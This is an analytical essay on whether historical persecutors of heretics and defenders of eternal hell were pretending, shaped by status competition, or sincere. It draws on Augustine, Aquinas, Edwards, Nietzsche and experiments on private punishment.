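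In practice, harsh sentences also burden the people who demand them, who may have to pay for prisons or see their own relatives condemned. Punishment after death does not burden the living in these ways, so little might stop a congregation that competed over hell from demanding eternal torment. But the example assumes that harshness earns esteem. If the members admired mercy, the same competition would shorten the sentence every year. Outbidding can explain why a group such as the Red Guards becomes more extreme in a trait it already admires, but not why it admires that trait.

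### Nietzsche on the revenge of the powerless

In the First Essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche argues that Christian values came from people who were too weak to take revenge on their masters and made virtues of their weakness. They called their cowardice meekness, and their inability to take revenge forgiveness. They still wanted revenge, but they called it "the triumph of righteousness" and expected God to carry it out. In terms of status, people who ranked low under the old values created new ones, under which weakness was a merit and those who had ranked above them would go to hell.

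Dante wrote over the gate of his hell that eternal love had helped to make it. Nietzsche replies in section 15 that the words "eternal hate" would be better justified over the gate of the Christian paradise. He quotes Thomas Aquinas on how the blessed will see the punishments of the damned, and then, at much greater length, Tertullian, a Christian writer of around the year 200. Tertullian told Christians to stay away from the Roman games because they had a better spectacle to look forward to. On the day of judgement they would see kings groaning in the darkness, the governors who had persecuted Christians melting in the flames, and philosophers burning beside the pupils they had misled. He wondered what he would laugh at first, and said the tragic actors would be worth hearing because they would be louder in a tragedy of their own.

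Nietzsche argues that Christians profess love but feel hatred underneath, so they would be no gentler if they dropped the pretence. People who accuse others of hypocrisy often assume the reverse, that someone professes a cruel creed but is kinder underneath.

Tertullian is clearly delighted, and he wrote at a time when Roman officials did kill Christians. But two quotations are weak evidence of what ordinary believers felt, and Nietzsche also makes sweeping claims about whole peoples, including Romans and Jews. His theory also has trouble explaining later history. When Aquinas was writing in the thirteenth century, the church had powerful inquisitors and could tell kings to clear their lands of heretics. Nietzsche's defenders could answer that the powerful inherited a value the powerless had created. This answer would rely on the formation view's central claim, that people can sincerely hold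 a value long after the rivalry that produced it has ended.

### Does it explain too much?

The formation view can account for sincere fanatics such as the young Koestler, and it explains why sincere people in different times and places disagree so widely. Storr gives the example of Marie Stopes, the British birth control campaigner whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium, who also wrote that there was an "urgent duty" to stop people she considered unfit from having children. What earns people status can change within a lifetime. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe research among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, who still respect good hunters, although formal schooling and fluent Spanish now better predict who has influence in the community.

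Critics can object that the view fits almost any behaviour. On this view, a villager who demands that heretics burn is seeking status, and one who begs for mercy is seeking it too, from people who admire mercy. Storr told Engage Britain that people who refused to wear masks were no less conformist than those who wore them, because they were following their own group's rules. Byrnes similarly thinks rebels have usually taken their norms from somewhere else, perhaps from film characters or historical figures. If people can seek status from an imaginary audience, and that audience can approve of anything, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the view.

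Turner finds much of Storr's book obvious and thinks he neglects material rewards. He lists money, power and the size of a logo on a handbag as status symbols, as if they were equivalent, but money and power transform people's lives. Winning a group's respect can also bring a better job or a bigger house, so a student who denounced her teacher may have wanted what status could get her. Turner concedes that people also value status that brings no material reward. She recalls the writer Laurie Lee, who as a poor boy living on boiled cabbage would look at a map of the British Empire and feel like a centurion.

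Defenders can answer the first objection by pointing to what the theory rules out. It implies that people take their values mainly from those they admire. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore or flout the norms of 40-year-olds. If teenagers absorbed values equally from everyone around them, that would count against the theory. The theory also implies that people who barely feel approval should treat moral rules as means to other ends, and Byrnes thinks this is true of sociopaths. He accepts that the theory can't predict which values a group will come to reward, and calls the outcome "under-determined and unpredictable".

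He sets one limit on it by arguing that moral movements draw on feelings people already have, such as compassion, spite and righteous indignation, which is why nobody campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves. This makes the formation view more plausible but also more modest. A preacher's congregation may have taught his apprentice to direct his indignation at heretics, and rewarded him for expressing more of it every year, but it did not have to teach him to feel indignant when he believed someone had done a terrible wrong.

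## The view that the condemnation was sincere

The apprentice may have been indignant simply because he believed that heretics were leading his neighbours into endless torment. If so, he would have wanted someone to stop them whether or not the preacher praised him for it. On the sincerity view, many people who condemned heretics did so for this reason.

Some of those who condemned heretics wanted to protect other people. They cared about their neighbours as most people do, but had extraordinary beliefs about what happens after death. Others wanted heretics to suffer because they believed that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is therefore good in itself, a view philosophers call retributivism. Many writers, including Thomas Aquinas, made both arguments.

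### Augustine's case for using force

In Augustine's time the Catholics of Roman North Africa had a rival church, the Donatists, who had broken away about a century earlier in a dispute over a bishop of Carthage. Augustine at first opposed using the law against them. The Catholic website Fish Eaters notes that in 392 he promised that Catholics would appeal to reason and scripture, not to fear of the government. By 408 he had changed his mind, and he explained why in *Letter 93* to Vincentius, the bishop of a small Donatist splinter group.

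Augustine had worried that force would fill the church with people who only pretended to be Catholics. His colleagues answered with examples, starting with his own home town. It had once been wholly Donatist, but its people had become Catholic out of fear of the emperor's laws and now detested their former beliefs. Converts gave him different reasons for being grateful for the laws. Some had wanted to change sides for years but were afraid of offending their own party. Others had been Donatists only because their parents were, and had never looked into the matter until the law gave them a reason to. Augustine compares the laws to tying up a man who is delirious with fever and running towards his death, who will hate whoever ties him up but thank him after recovering.

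Augustine made the case at greater length around 417 in *A Treatise Concerning the Correction of the Donatists* (Letter 185), which New Advent publishes in English. He imagines two men who refuse to believe that the house they are in is about to fall down. He thinks it would be cruel to leave them there, and that if one threatens to kill himself when the rescuers come in, they should still save the other. He was thinking of Donatists who said they would burn themselves to death if the authorities enforced the laws. He asks whether it is loving to abandon everyone else to the fires of hell for fear of "the shortlived fires of the furnace for a few". He says the church persecutes "in the spirit of love".

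His reasoning can be set out in five premises:

1. People who die outside the Catholic Church suffer forever.
2. Donatists are outside it and keep others outside.
3. Fines and exile bring many of them back, and those who return reluctantly often come to believe.
4. Suffering forever is far worse than losing money or a home.
5. It is right to do people a small harm if nothing else will save them, or others, from a much greater one.

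It follows that the authorities should fine and exile Donatists. A person can accept the last two premises without being cruel, though many people would reject the fifth when it is applied to an adult who has made up his own mind. The conclusion is alarming mainly because of the first three premises, which are claims about how the world works.

Augustine had poor evidence for the third. He relied on what converts said, and the law would have punished them for saying anything else. Kuran's theory predicts that people in this position will profess gratitude whether or not they feel it. Augustine partly saw this problem, admitting in Letter 185 that many Donatists had come back in "feigned reconciliation". But he says that most of these came to believe sincerely once they had got used to Catholic worship and heard the preaching, which is the process that the formation view describes.

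Augustine's letters are also public arguments for a policy that helped his own side. The emperors had ordered Donatist churches and their property transferred to the Catholics, and Donatists accused the Catholics of greed. Augustine replied that no greedy man tries to persuade others to share what he has, and that Donatist clergy who came over could keep their rank. This is a fair answer to the charge of greed, but he may also have wanted his side to win. Catholics were also concerned for their safety. Augustine describes how Donatists beat the bishop of Bagai at his own altar, stabbed him in the groin and threw him from a tower, leaving him for dead.

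Still, his change of mind is some evidence that he meant what he wrote. Someone who only wanted Donatists to suffer would not have cared whether the laws converted them. He also approved of the laws sparing Donatists the death penalty. But he assumed that everyone praised the laws that made pagan sacrifice a capital crime.

### How an endless harm outweighs any other

Augustine's five premises don't require the authorities to stop at fines. Suppose burning a heretic is as bad for him as 1,000 hours in hell, counting both the pain and the years of life he loses. His death may save one other person from hell, because he can no longer preach. If the chance of this is *p*, and the other person would have spent *t* hours in hell, the execution prevents *p* × *t* hours of torment on average. It prevents more suffering than it causes if *t* is greater than 1,000/*p*.

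| Chance that the execution saves one person | Time in hell after which the execution prevents more suffering than it causes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 14 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 114 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 114,000 years |

Hell lasts longer than any of the times in the table, and it still would if burning were a million times worse, which would make those times a million times longer. A ruler who thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that hell exists multiplies *p* by 0.01 and still gets a finite number of years. So a kind person who reasons this way, and is not certain that hell is a myth, can justify almost any cruelty that might save one soul.

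The same reasoning can count against executions, because a dead heretic can no longer repent. Suppose a heretic has a 1 in 20 chance of repenting if he lives out his life, and will lead three people to hell if he is left free. Executing him would save those three but lose 0.05 of a soul on average. Locking him up where nobody can hear him would also save the three, and would keep his chance of repenting. Anyone who wanted only to save souls would therefore prefer secure imprisonment to execution, unless they thought a public execution would frighten others away from heresy.

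Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition 1947), considers the objection that executed heretics lose the opportunity to repent. He answers that the church warns a heretic twice. If the heretic is still stubborn, the church gives up hope of converting him and, for the sake of other people's salvation, hands him over to the secular court to be killed. A heretic who repents the first time keeps his life. One who relapses and repents again receives penance, so that he can still reach heaven, but the church does not save him from execution, because he might relapse once more and infect others, and because other people would feel safer about falling into heresy if he escaped punishment. Aquinas holds that love requires us to wish people eternal life, but to wish them a longer life on earth only if that does not endanger anyone's salvation.

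The historian Brad Gregory, in *Salvation at Stake* (1999), argues that many sixteenth-century persecutors reasoned along similar lines.

### What heretics were thought to deserve

In the same article, Aquinas separates his remarks about protecting others from a reason that concerns the heretics' "own side", meaning their sin. He writes that corrupting the faith, which gives life to the soul, is worse than forging money, which supports life on earth. Rulers put forgers to death, so heretics deserve death even more. Forgery and heresy are both bad partly because of what they do to other people, so the comparison is not purely retributive. But Aquinas uses that harm to measure what the heretic deserves, and his argument does not depend on the execution helping anyone.

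The argument also depends on the premise that forgers deserve to die. A reader who thinks a forger deserves five years in prison could accept every other step and conclude only that a heretic deserves more than five years. Aquinas reasoned consistently from the penalties of his own society.

Aquinas and Augustine, who both defended the persecution of heretics, explained heresy by the desire for status long before anyone on LessWrong explained persecutors' convictions that way. Aquinas quotes Augustine's description of a heretic as someone who takes up false opinions for worldly gain, especially to rule over others and be honoured by them. He does not accept this as the definition of heresy, but he thinks heresy comes from pride or greed when it does not come from a deluded imagination. Augustine told Vincentius that Donatists who knew the truth held out because they were afraid of losing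 other people's esteem.

### An offence against an infinite God

Christian writers expected others besides heretics to go to hell, and the main arguments for endless punishment cover everyone who dies without repenting of a serious sin. An obvious difficulty for these arguments is that the punishment never ends, even though the sin is over quickly.

Aquinas replies that the length of a punishment does not normally match the length of the crime. A murder may take only a moment, but courts banish murderers for life. He also argues that a punishment should last as long as the disorder the sin has caused. A serious sin destroys the love that connects a person to God, and the sinner cannot restore it by his own efforts, any more than a man who has lost his eyes can restore his sight.

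Other writers argued from the greatness of the victim. According to *Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of*, an encyclopedia article, the eleventh-century theologian Anselm held that people owe God perfect honour, so that any sin leaves them with an infinite debt. Haratine and Smith (2023), in *An Anselmian Defense of Hell*, still defend a retributive hell on the basis of his theory of justice. The American preacher Jonathan Edwards set out the fullest version in a sermon of 1734. Edwards, in *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners*, reasons as follows:

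1. A crime is worse the more strongly we are obliged to do the opposite. Hating someone, for example, is worse the more we are obliged to love them.
2. Our obligation to love, honour and obey someone is in proportion to how lovely, honourable and authoritative they are.
3. God is infinitely lovely and honourable and has infinite authority.
4. Sin against God therefore breaks an infinite obligation and is infinitely bad.
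5. A just punishment is in proportion to the crime.
6. Sinners therefore deserve an infinite punishment, and a punishment becomes infinite by lasting forever.

He answers the objection that some sins are trivial with a comparison from geometry. An infinitely long line has no volume if it has no width or thickness, but if it has any width and thickness, however small, its volume is greater than that of any finite object. In the same way, he argues, an act with no fault deserves no punishment, but even the smallest fault is infinite because it offends an infinite God.

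Edwards assumes, as most people do, that punishment should fit the crime. He differs from most people in what he believes about the victim. His argument is in this respect more like Augustine's than it first appears, because both start from a widely shared value and add something immense that most people today do not believe in.

### Objections and replies

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a stronger version of the argument, in which justice not only allows God to punish sinners forever but requires it. Critics have disputed several of its steps.

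One step in the argument is that every sin is a crime against God. If Smith steals Jones's wallet and has never heard of God, he seems to have wronged only Jones. Defenders reply that anyone who harms a baby also wrongs its mother, because the baby is precious to her and depends on her. In their view, all people are precious to God and depend on him, so a theft from Jones also wrongs God.

This reply makes it harder to claim that crimes are worse when the victim has higher status. Killing a human being does seem worse than killing a dog. But a person's status seems not to matter when the harm reaches them indirectly. It is no worse to kill a saint's best friend than to kill a criminal's. Defenders can say that status depends on the kind of being someone is, and that saints and criminals are both human. A crime against God would then still be worse than one against a person, but a crime against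 a king would no longer be worse than one against a commoner.

Aquinas illustrates the claim about status by saying that it is worse to strike the sovereign than a private person, which would have sounded obvious in the thirteenth century but sounds much less so in a country where the law protects everyone equally. So ideas about rank probably helped make endless punishment seem reasonable. But these writers' views about God's standing do not show that they were competing for status themselves.

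Another objection is that the argument makes all sins equally bad. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig points out that courts treat a planned murder as worse than one committed in a rage, and it would be unjust to give everyone the same sentence. Defenders suggest that all the damned stay in hell forever but that some suffer in harsher conditions than others. Aquinas wrote that if sins deserved infinite punishment in every respect, the punishments of all mortal sins would be equal, since one infinite is not greater than another. He concluded that the damned suffer an infinite loss, because they lose God, while their pain never stops but is limited in intensity.

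Christians believe that God forgives some people who deserve hell, so it is unclear why he would not forgive everyone. Some defenders answer that God wants to display his justice as well as his mercy, though critics could reply that he would then be using the damned as a means to an end. Others answer that God is willing to forgive everyone but some people refuse. This gives up much of the retributive view, because the damned then choose hell themselves. Many philosophers now defend hell this way, saying that God respects people's freedom to reject him. Someone who believes this need not want anybody to suffer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, the great majority of Christian philosophers who have written about hell in recent decades think that God's saving love extends to all people equally, which Augustine denied.

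### Whether the saved enjoy the sight of hell

Nietzsche took Aquinas's remark about the blessed watching the damned as a sign of hatred. The remark comes from a supplement to the *Summa*, which editors compiled from an earlier work of his. New Advent's *Question 94. The relations of the saints towards the damned* contains the whole discussion. Aquinas first argues that the blessed see the sufferings of the damned, because people appreciate a thing more when they can compare it with its opposite. He then says that the blessed feel no pity, because to pity someone is to wish their misery would end, and the blessed cannot reasonably wish for something impossible and unjust.

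In the third article, Aquinas considers whether the blessed rejoice in the punishment of the damned. He says that taking pleasure in another person's suffering as such is a form of hatred, and that the blessed do not do it. They rejoice in God's justice and in their own escape, and the suffering of the damned causes this joy only indirectly. Similarly, a woman might be glad that a court has jailed her brother's killer, because justice has been done, but take no pleasure in hearing that he has a toothache.

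Edwards agrees. In a sermon reproduced in CCEL's *Why the sufferings of the wicked will not be cause of grief*, he says that the saints, unlike the devil, do not enjoy misery for its own sake. They rejoice because they care more about the glory of God than about the welfare of "thousands and millions of souls". Yet he also imagines them hearing the shrieks of the damned and rejoicing all the more at their own good fortune. But Sam Storms' *Hell and the Happiness of Heaven Part IV* explains that Edwards thought it wicked for the living to look at a lost person without sorrow. He believed we have to love everyone in this life because, for all we know, God loves them, and that only in heaven will people learn whom God has rejected.

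Nietzsche could say that the distinction between enjoying justice and enjoying pain is a respectable cover for enjoying pain. The two pleasures are distinct in principle, because if the damned could satisfy justice without suffering, Aquinas's saints would be just as happy, while people who secretly enjoyed the suffering would be disappointed. Neither Aquinas nor Edwards thought this could happen, so we cannot tell from their writings how they would have felt about it. But both treat pleasure in suffering as shameful, and Edwards tells his readers to grieve for the very people whose punishment he defends. It would be odd to preach this to a congregation that rewarded its members for hating the lost.

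### What a change of belief would remove

Suppose two inquisitors, Martin and Konrad, become certain that nobody suffers after death. Martin had heretics burned to keep other people out of hell. He now has no reason to continue, and may be horrified by what he has done. Konrad had them burned because he thought they deserved to suffer for insulting God. He still believes in God, so he now thinks heretics will escape most of the punishment they have earned, and he might want the courts to be harsher than before.

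If Konrad also stops believing in God, he loses Edwards's argument for endless punishment, because heresy no longer wrongs an infinite being. He may still think that thieves and murderers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did. But if he still wants heretics to suffer forever, he wants something for which neither Edwards nor Aquinas gave a reason. Some people have somewhat similar attitudes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in which between 19 and 25 per cent of respondents in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey gave consistent answers in favour of creating a hell if there were none, although the question was about evil people, not heretics.

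This distinction affects Dai's guess that the morality of eternal torture is an error. If most persecutors were like Martin, Dai is right that they did not really value the torment of heretics, but their error was about the facts, and competition for status is not needed to explain it. If most were like Konrad, telling them the facts would not be enough, and anyone who calls their attitude an error has to say what is wrong with the value itself. Similarly, a Red Guard who beat her teacher may have believed that the teacher was plotting to bring back the landlords, in which case proof of the teacher's innocence should have stopped her. Or she may have thought that the teacher deserved a beating for being a landlord's daughter, whether or not the teacher was plotting anything.

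Real people don't divide as sharply as Martin and Konrad. Augustine used force to rescue people from hell, but he saw hell itself as deserved punishment. People also tend to believe what suits them, so somebody who already wants heretics to suffer will find it easier to believe in hell and harder to give the belief up.

### Why people might condemn others without seeking status

Defenders of the sincerity view do not have to explain where moral condemnation comes from, but their case looks stronger if condemnation could have evolved for reasons other than status. Psychologists have proposed at least two such reasons.

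Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban (2013), in *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality*, argue that condemnation helps bystanders choose sides. Suppose two villagers quarrel over a field while eight others look on. If the eight join their own friends, they may split four against four and have a long and damaging fight. If they always join the stronger man, nobody gets hurt, but he learns he can take any field he likes. They can avoid both outcomes by siding against whichever man has broken a rule that everyone knows. The quarrel is then nine against one, and the one gives in. On this theory, moral judgement is an alternative to siding with people of high rank.

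The theory explains why people condemn acts that harm nobody. A rule against a harmless act, such as denying the Trinity, can coordinate bystanders as well as any other rule if it is clear and public. The theory also explains why people argue so fiercely about what the rules should be, since each person wants rules that usually put their own opponents in the wrong. But it does not show that the bystanders are sincere. A villager who joins the eight only to be on the winning side helps to end the quarrel as much as one who is truly outraged.

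Sincerity plays a larger role in the second theory. In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved a sense of fairness because they could choose whom to work with. Suppose two equally skilled fishermen catch 12 kilograms together, and each could easily find another partner who would share equally. If one offers the other only 4 kilograms, he will soon be fishing alone, and if he offers 8, he goes home with less than he could have had. Over many generations, people who wanted to share fairly did best. Being fair was the most reliable way to seem fair, because people who only calculated when it was safe to cheat sometimes miscalculated and lost their partners.

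This theory is closer to the status hypothesis than the first, because a fisherman's partners choose him for his reputation. But he needs them to trust him and does not need to rank above anyone, so he has no reason to outdo his neighbours in harshness. A reputation for demanding savage punishments might even put partners off. The theory holds that people punish to restore the balance between a wrongdoer and a victim, which explains why they want punishment in proportion to the wrong. It does not explain why anyone would want endless punishment, unless they also believed, as Edwards did, that the wrong was infinite.

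## What would tell the three views apart

At a village meeting, a woman named Lotte demands a heretic's death. All three views can explain this, but they differ on what she would do if one part of her situation changed and the rest stayed the same.

| Change in Lotte's situation | Pretence view | Formation view | Sincerity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find out what she says | She stops condemning | She goes on, perhaps less fiercely | She goes on |
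| Condemning costs her more than any audience repays | She stops | She may go on | She may go on |
| The village comes to admire mercy | She soon stops | She softens slowly, and children who grow up there never become harsh | She goes on unless she hears a good reason to stop |
| She learns that heresy endangers nobody's soul | She goes on while it pays | She mostly goes on, and may find another reason | She stops if she wanted to protect people, but not if she thinks heretics deserve it |
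| She thinks it over calmly and well informed | She admits she never wanted it | She may keep the value or drop it | She keeps it if her reasons hold up |

The pretence column describes someone who knows she is pretending. If Lotte has deceived herself, she might go on condemning heretics when she is alone, because she believes her own words, but she should lose interest once condemning them requires sacrifice.

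The formation and sincerity views make similar predictions in the first two rows because, under both, Lotte really wants the heretic punished. They differ on how she came to want it, so to tell them apart we would have to know how her opinions changed over the years.

### What a motive is for and what a person wants

*Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) distinguishes ultimate explanations of why a behaviour exists from proximate explanations of how it works.

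Suppose a father sits up all night with his feverish daughter. The ultimate explanation is that people who cared for their children left more descendants. The proximate explanation is that he is frightened and wants her to get well. He isn't trying to spread his genes. If someone offered him ten other healthy children of his own in exchange for her life, he would be horrified, even though he would pass on more of his genes. Many people love adopted children who carry none of their genes.

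Moral anger may likewise exist because condemnation earns status, even if status isn't what Lotte wants. Condemnation usually brings both punishment for the heretic and admiration for Lotte, so we could find out which she wants by separating them. In one case, the heretic escapes, but the neighbours admire Lotte as much as if she had caught him. In the other, the authorities punish him, but nobody ever learns that she helped. If she would prefer the second outcome, she wants the punishment, even if people feel such anger only because it won their ancestors admiration.

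The same distinction applies within a single life. Lotte's neighbours may have taught her to hate heretics by praising her for it. Their praise would then explain where the hatred came from, but it would not be her goal.

If condemning others improves a person's reputation, sincere anger may work better than pretence. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, note that others may think badly of people who seem calculating about morality. Someone who is angry without calculating avoids this problem. So evidence that condemnation improves people's reputations does not favour the pretence view over the other two.

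### Condemning in private

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people privately hold a view without finding out what any one of them thinks. Suppose they show 500 villagers three harmless statements, such as "The harvest was good", and ask each villager only how many they agree with. The average is 1.4. They show another 500 villagers the same statements and a fourth, that heretics deserve endless torment, and the average is 1.7. The difference suggests that about 30 per cent agree with the fourth statement. If 80 per cent say at village meetings that they agree with it, about half the village is pretending.

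The anger of the 30 per cent is sincere, but it may still depend on status. Jordan and Rand argue that people often act by default as if their reputation were at stake, because it usually is and because checking for hidden observers takes effort. Some people may also want to look good in their own eyes, and that motive would remain even without an audience.

Jordan and Rand therefore propose a test that works without an audience. They imagine an office worker who misses a collection for the homeless because she is in a meeting. After leaving the office, she sees a stranger insult a homeless person. No colleague will learn how she responds. But she has had no chance to show her generosity by donating, so rebuking the stranger would help her reputation more than usual if a colleague saw it. Jordan and Rand predict that she will be angrier than if she had been at the collection.

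Another possible explanation is that people who refused to donate go easy on the stranger because they sympathise with him or don't want to be hypocrites. If so, the chance to donate would reduce anger only among those who refused. If the signalling theory is right, it would also reduce anger among donors, who have already shown that they are generous. In experiments with small sums, Jordan and Rand found a small effect in the direction they predicted.

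Such an effect would be hard to explain if anger depended only on how bad the offence was. But it does not show that the office worker is pretending. She is really angry, and probably doesn't know that the missed collection has anything to do with it.

### Costs that no audience repays

People who die for a cause may win great standing among their own people, though they seem to give up more than any audience could give them in return. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions Japanese soldiers who saw death for the Emperor as the highest honour. A soldier can look forward to that honour before he dies, and his family may benefit afterwards. Some martyrs also expect a reward from God. Interviews with failed suicide bombers suggest that many of them literally believed in heaven and hell, so they may have thought they had more to gain than to lose.

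Martyrdom also shows that a man values his faith, but not that he wants anyone else to suffer. A judge who ruins his career by convicting his patron's son of heresy would be better evidence of that. Even he might be hoping to impress stricter colleagues, so the best evidence would be a sacrifice he expected nobody to discover.

Offers of payment can also help tell the views apart. Psychologists call a value sacred if the people who hold it refuse to trade it for anything else, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that attempts to bargain over such values can easily backfire. If Lotte only wanted a more comfortable life, a large enough sum should persuade her to drop the accusation. If the offer makes her angrier, she probably wants something that money cannot buy. That could still be status, because turning down a bribe in front of the neighbours would impress them, so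 the offer would have to be secret.

### When the rewards change

Timur Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people who falsify their preferences dislike doing it. Pretenders should therefore stop soon after the pressure on them ends. But the fall of a regime usually creates new pressure in the opposite direction. In *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a summary of Kuran's paper on the revolutions of 1989, Gimelstein (2013) writes that people who join the opposition late claim they always opposed the old regime, even if they did not.

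A former Red Guard who says in 1985 that she never hated her teacher may therefore be misrepresenting herself, as she may have been when she called him a class enemy in 1966. If she wrote to her sister in 1966 that she felt sick after the struggle session, that letter would be much better evidence that she had been pretending, because writing it was dangerous. If she still defends the beating in 1985, when most people around her find it shameful, that is some evidence that she meant what she said in 1966. But she might be trying to keep the respect of old comrades, so it would help to know whether she still saw any.

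The speed of the change matters too. If she was pretending, she could stop within days. If years of praise shaped what she wanted, her hatred might take years to fade or might never fade, while students who started school after 1976 would not acquire it. But a quick change could also be sincere, if she had learned that the accusations were false.

### Correcting the facts

The survey question about creating a hell, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, asks people to suppose that there is no hell, which separates their values from their factual beliefs. A Christian who accepts hell only because she believes God made it can answer no. Someone who answers yes wants evil people to suffer forever even if God hasn't arranged it.

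Another question, which did not mention hell, was whether respondents would create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. Depending on the country, between 7 and 23 per cent said they would and gave consistent answers to two further questions. This suggests that correcting beliefs about the afterlife would not change everyone's mind. But agreeing required no sacrifice, and the analysis excluded about two thirds of the 3,082 participants for not meeting its criteria. Wanting to create hell also had a modest correlation (0.25) with sadism, so some respondents may simply like the thought of other people's pain, which is neither a bid for status nor a moral motive.

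If Lotte wanted to save souls, she should drop her demand when she learns that heretics endanger nobody's soul. If she keeps the demand and says the next day that heretics poison wells, she probably wasn't trying to save souls. She may want status, or she may think heretics deserve to die and find it easier to persuade others by talking about danger.

### Thinking it over

The people whose values are most in question may be the least willing to test them through calm reflection. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics resist further reflection because they are so certain they are right, and that they might endorse the same values even after it. The result also depends on how people reflect. If Lotte spends a year discussing heresy with a preacher she admires, she may come out with harsher views, and her friends' approval will have influenced her throughout. Which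 kind of reflection would reveal her true values is both a philosophical and a psychological question.

### Putting several tests together

Each test can rule something out without settling the matter. Suppose we start by thinking the three views are equally likely to be true of Lotte. We then learn she condemned heretics in a secret ballot. We put the chance of her doing so at 10 per cent if she was pretending, 80 per cent if competition for status had formed her values, and 90 per cent if the sincerity view is right. Later she learns that heresy endangers no souls, and she stops condemning heretics, although her neighbours still praise people who do. We put the chances of this at 10, 20 and 60 per cent respectively.

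| | Pretence | Formation | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the secret ballot | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| After she stops | 1% | 23% | 76% |

The ballot makes pretence unlikely but barely helps us choose between the other two views. Her later change of mind helps more, because her beliefs changed while the rewards stayed the same. The chances are invented, and different ones would give different results. But whatever chances we choose, evidence that all three views predict equally well favors none of them over the others.

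### A hypothesis that fits any evidence

A determined defender of the status hypothesis could explain away every result so far. If Lotte condemns heretics in private, the defender could say she is imagining an audience. If she ruins herself, she hopes posterity will admire her. If she changes her mind when she learns the facts, she wants to look reasonable.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962) described a similar problem with the theory of the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper told Adler about a case that did not seem to fit the theory. Adler immediately used the theory to explain it and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it "thousand-and-one-fold". Popper suspected Adler had used the theory to interpret each earlier case and then counted that case as further confirmation.

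In *Science as Falsification*, Popper imagines a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior. The first needs to prove he dares to commit a crime, and the second needs to prove he dares to attempt a rescue. Since the theory would have explained either act, neither is evidence for it.

Wei Dai's claim is broad enough to run the same risk. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that the vast majority of people do not care about working out what is right through careful philosophical reasoning, and are instead "playing status games with other focal points". One sincere inquisitor would not refute a claim about the vast majority, so testing it means finding out how common such people were. The claim also leaves out people who neither reason philosophically nor play status games, such as a peasant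 who believes his priest and fears for his children's souls.

The status hypothesis becomes testable if its defenders say in advance whose approval people want, what earns it, and how quickly people should change when it stops. Suppose two congregations hear the same sermons about heresy. One announces every year who has denounced the most heretics, while the other keeps all denunciations secret. After ten years, researchers compare what the members demand in public with what they think in private.

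If the members are pretending, the congregation that ranks its members should make harsher demands in public, but private opinions should be about the same in both congregations. If competition for status creates values, members of the congregation with rankings should be harsher in private as well. If people condemn heretics because of what they honestly believe about heresy, the ranking should make little difference to public demands or private opinions. Nobody is likely to run this experiment, but historians can look for schools or towns that had similar beliefs but rewarded zeal differently.

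If fiercer competition for status did not make people harsher, that would count against the status hypothesis. So would most people ceasing to condemn heretics once they learned that heresy was harmless, even though condemnation still earned praise and silence still earned suspicion. A few such people could be exceptions, but if there were many, approval would not have been what had kept them condemning heretics.

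Defenders of the status view could reply that competition for status formed people's values in childhood, and that those values no longer depend on anyone's approval. This may be true of many people, but it is a claim only about their past. It would need evidence about how they grew up, and it gives no reason to expect them to behave differently from people who came to the same values another way.

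## What people condemn and punish when nobody is watching

To study how people punish in private, researchers give them a chance to punish a stranger and vary who will find out. The offences are mild ones, such as keeping money that the offender could have shared, rather than heresy, and the punishment is usually a fine. The punisher has to pay to impose it and was not the person the offender cheated. Someone who punishes in secret therefore gains nothing obvious except knowing that the offender has lost money.

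### Fining a stranger

*Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, 2007) began with a game between two students at the University of Pennsylvania. If both cooperated, each would get $25. One cooperated, and the other then took $30 and left the first with nothing. The experimenters showed this outcome to 87 other students, gave each of them $10, and let them spend any part of it on fining the student who had taken the money. Each dollar spent cost the offender three.

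Some of the 87 participants sealed their money in envelopes and dropped the fine into a bin on the way out, so nobody could tell who had paid what. Others knew they would have to count out the fine in front of an experimenter. A third group knew they would have to stand up and announce their decision to about fifteen people.

| Who would know | Students | Share who paid for a fine | Average spent by everyone | Average spent by those who paid |
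|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31 | 42% | $1.06 | $2.54 |
| An experimenter | 26 | 65% | $2.54 | $3.88 |
| The whole room | 30 | 67% | $3.17 | $4.75 |

Students spent three times as much on punishment in front of the room as in secret, partly because more of them paid and partly because those who paid gave more. The average fine was $3.18 in secret, less than the $5 the offender had gained by cheating, and $9.51 in front of the room. Most of the increase occurred with just one experimenter watching, and the difference between one observer and a roomful was small enough to be chance.

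Still, about four in ten students paid to punish when nobody could know. One of them wrote that there was no reason not to keep as much money as possible, but that they "figured I should start deducting at least a little". None of the students in the watched groups wrote that they had punished because people would see. Independent raters who read the students' explanations found those from the watched groups somewhat angrier. If the raters were right, being watched may have made some of these students angrier, rather than just making them act angry. But Kurzban and colleagues warn that the difference was small and came from what people said about themselves. At least one student also lied to the room about the outcome of the game, which suggests that some people were well aware of the impression they were making.

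Because each group had only about 30 students, the true difference between the 42 and 67 per cent could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, 38 per cent punished in secret and 47 per cent in front of an experimenter, but the watched students were much more likely to spend over half their money on punishment.

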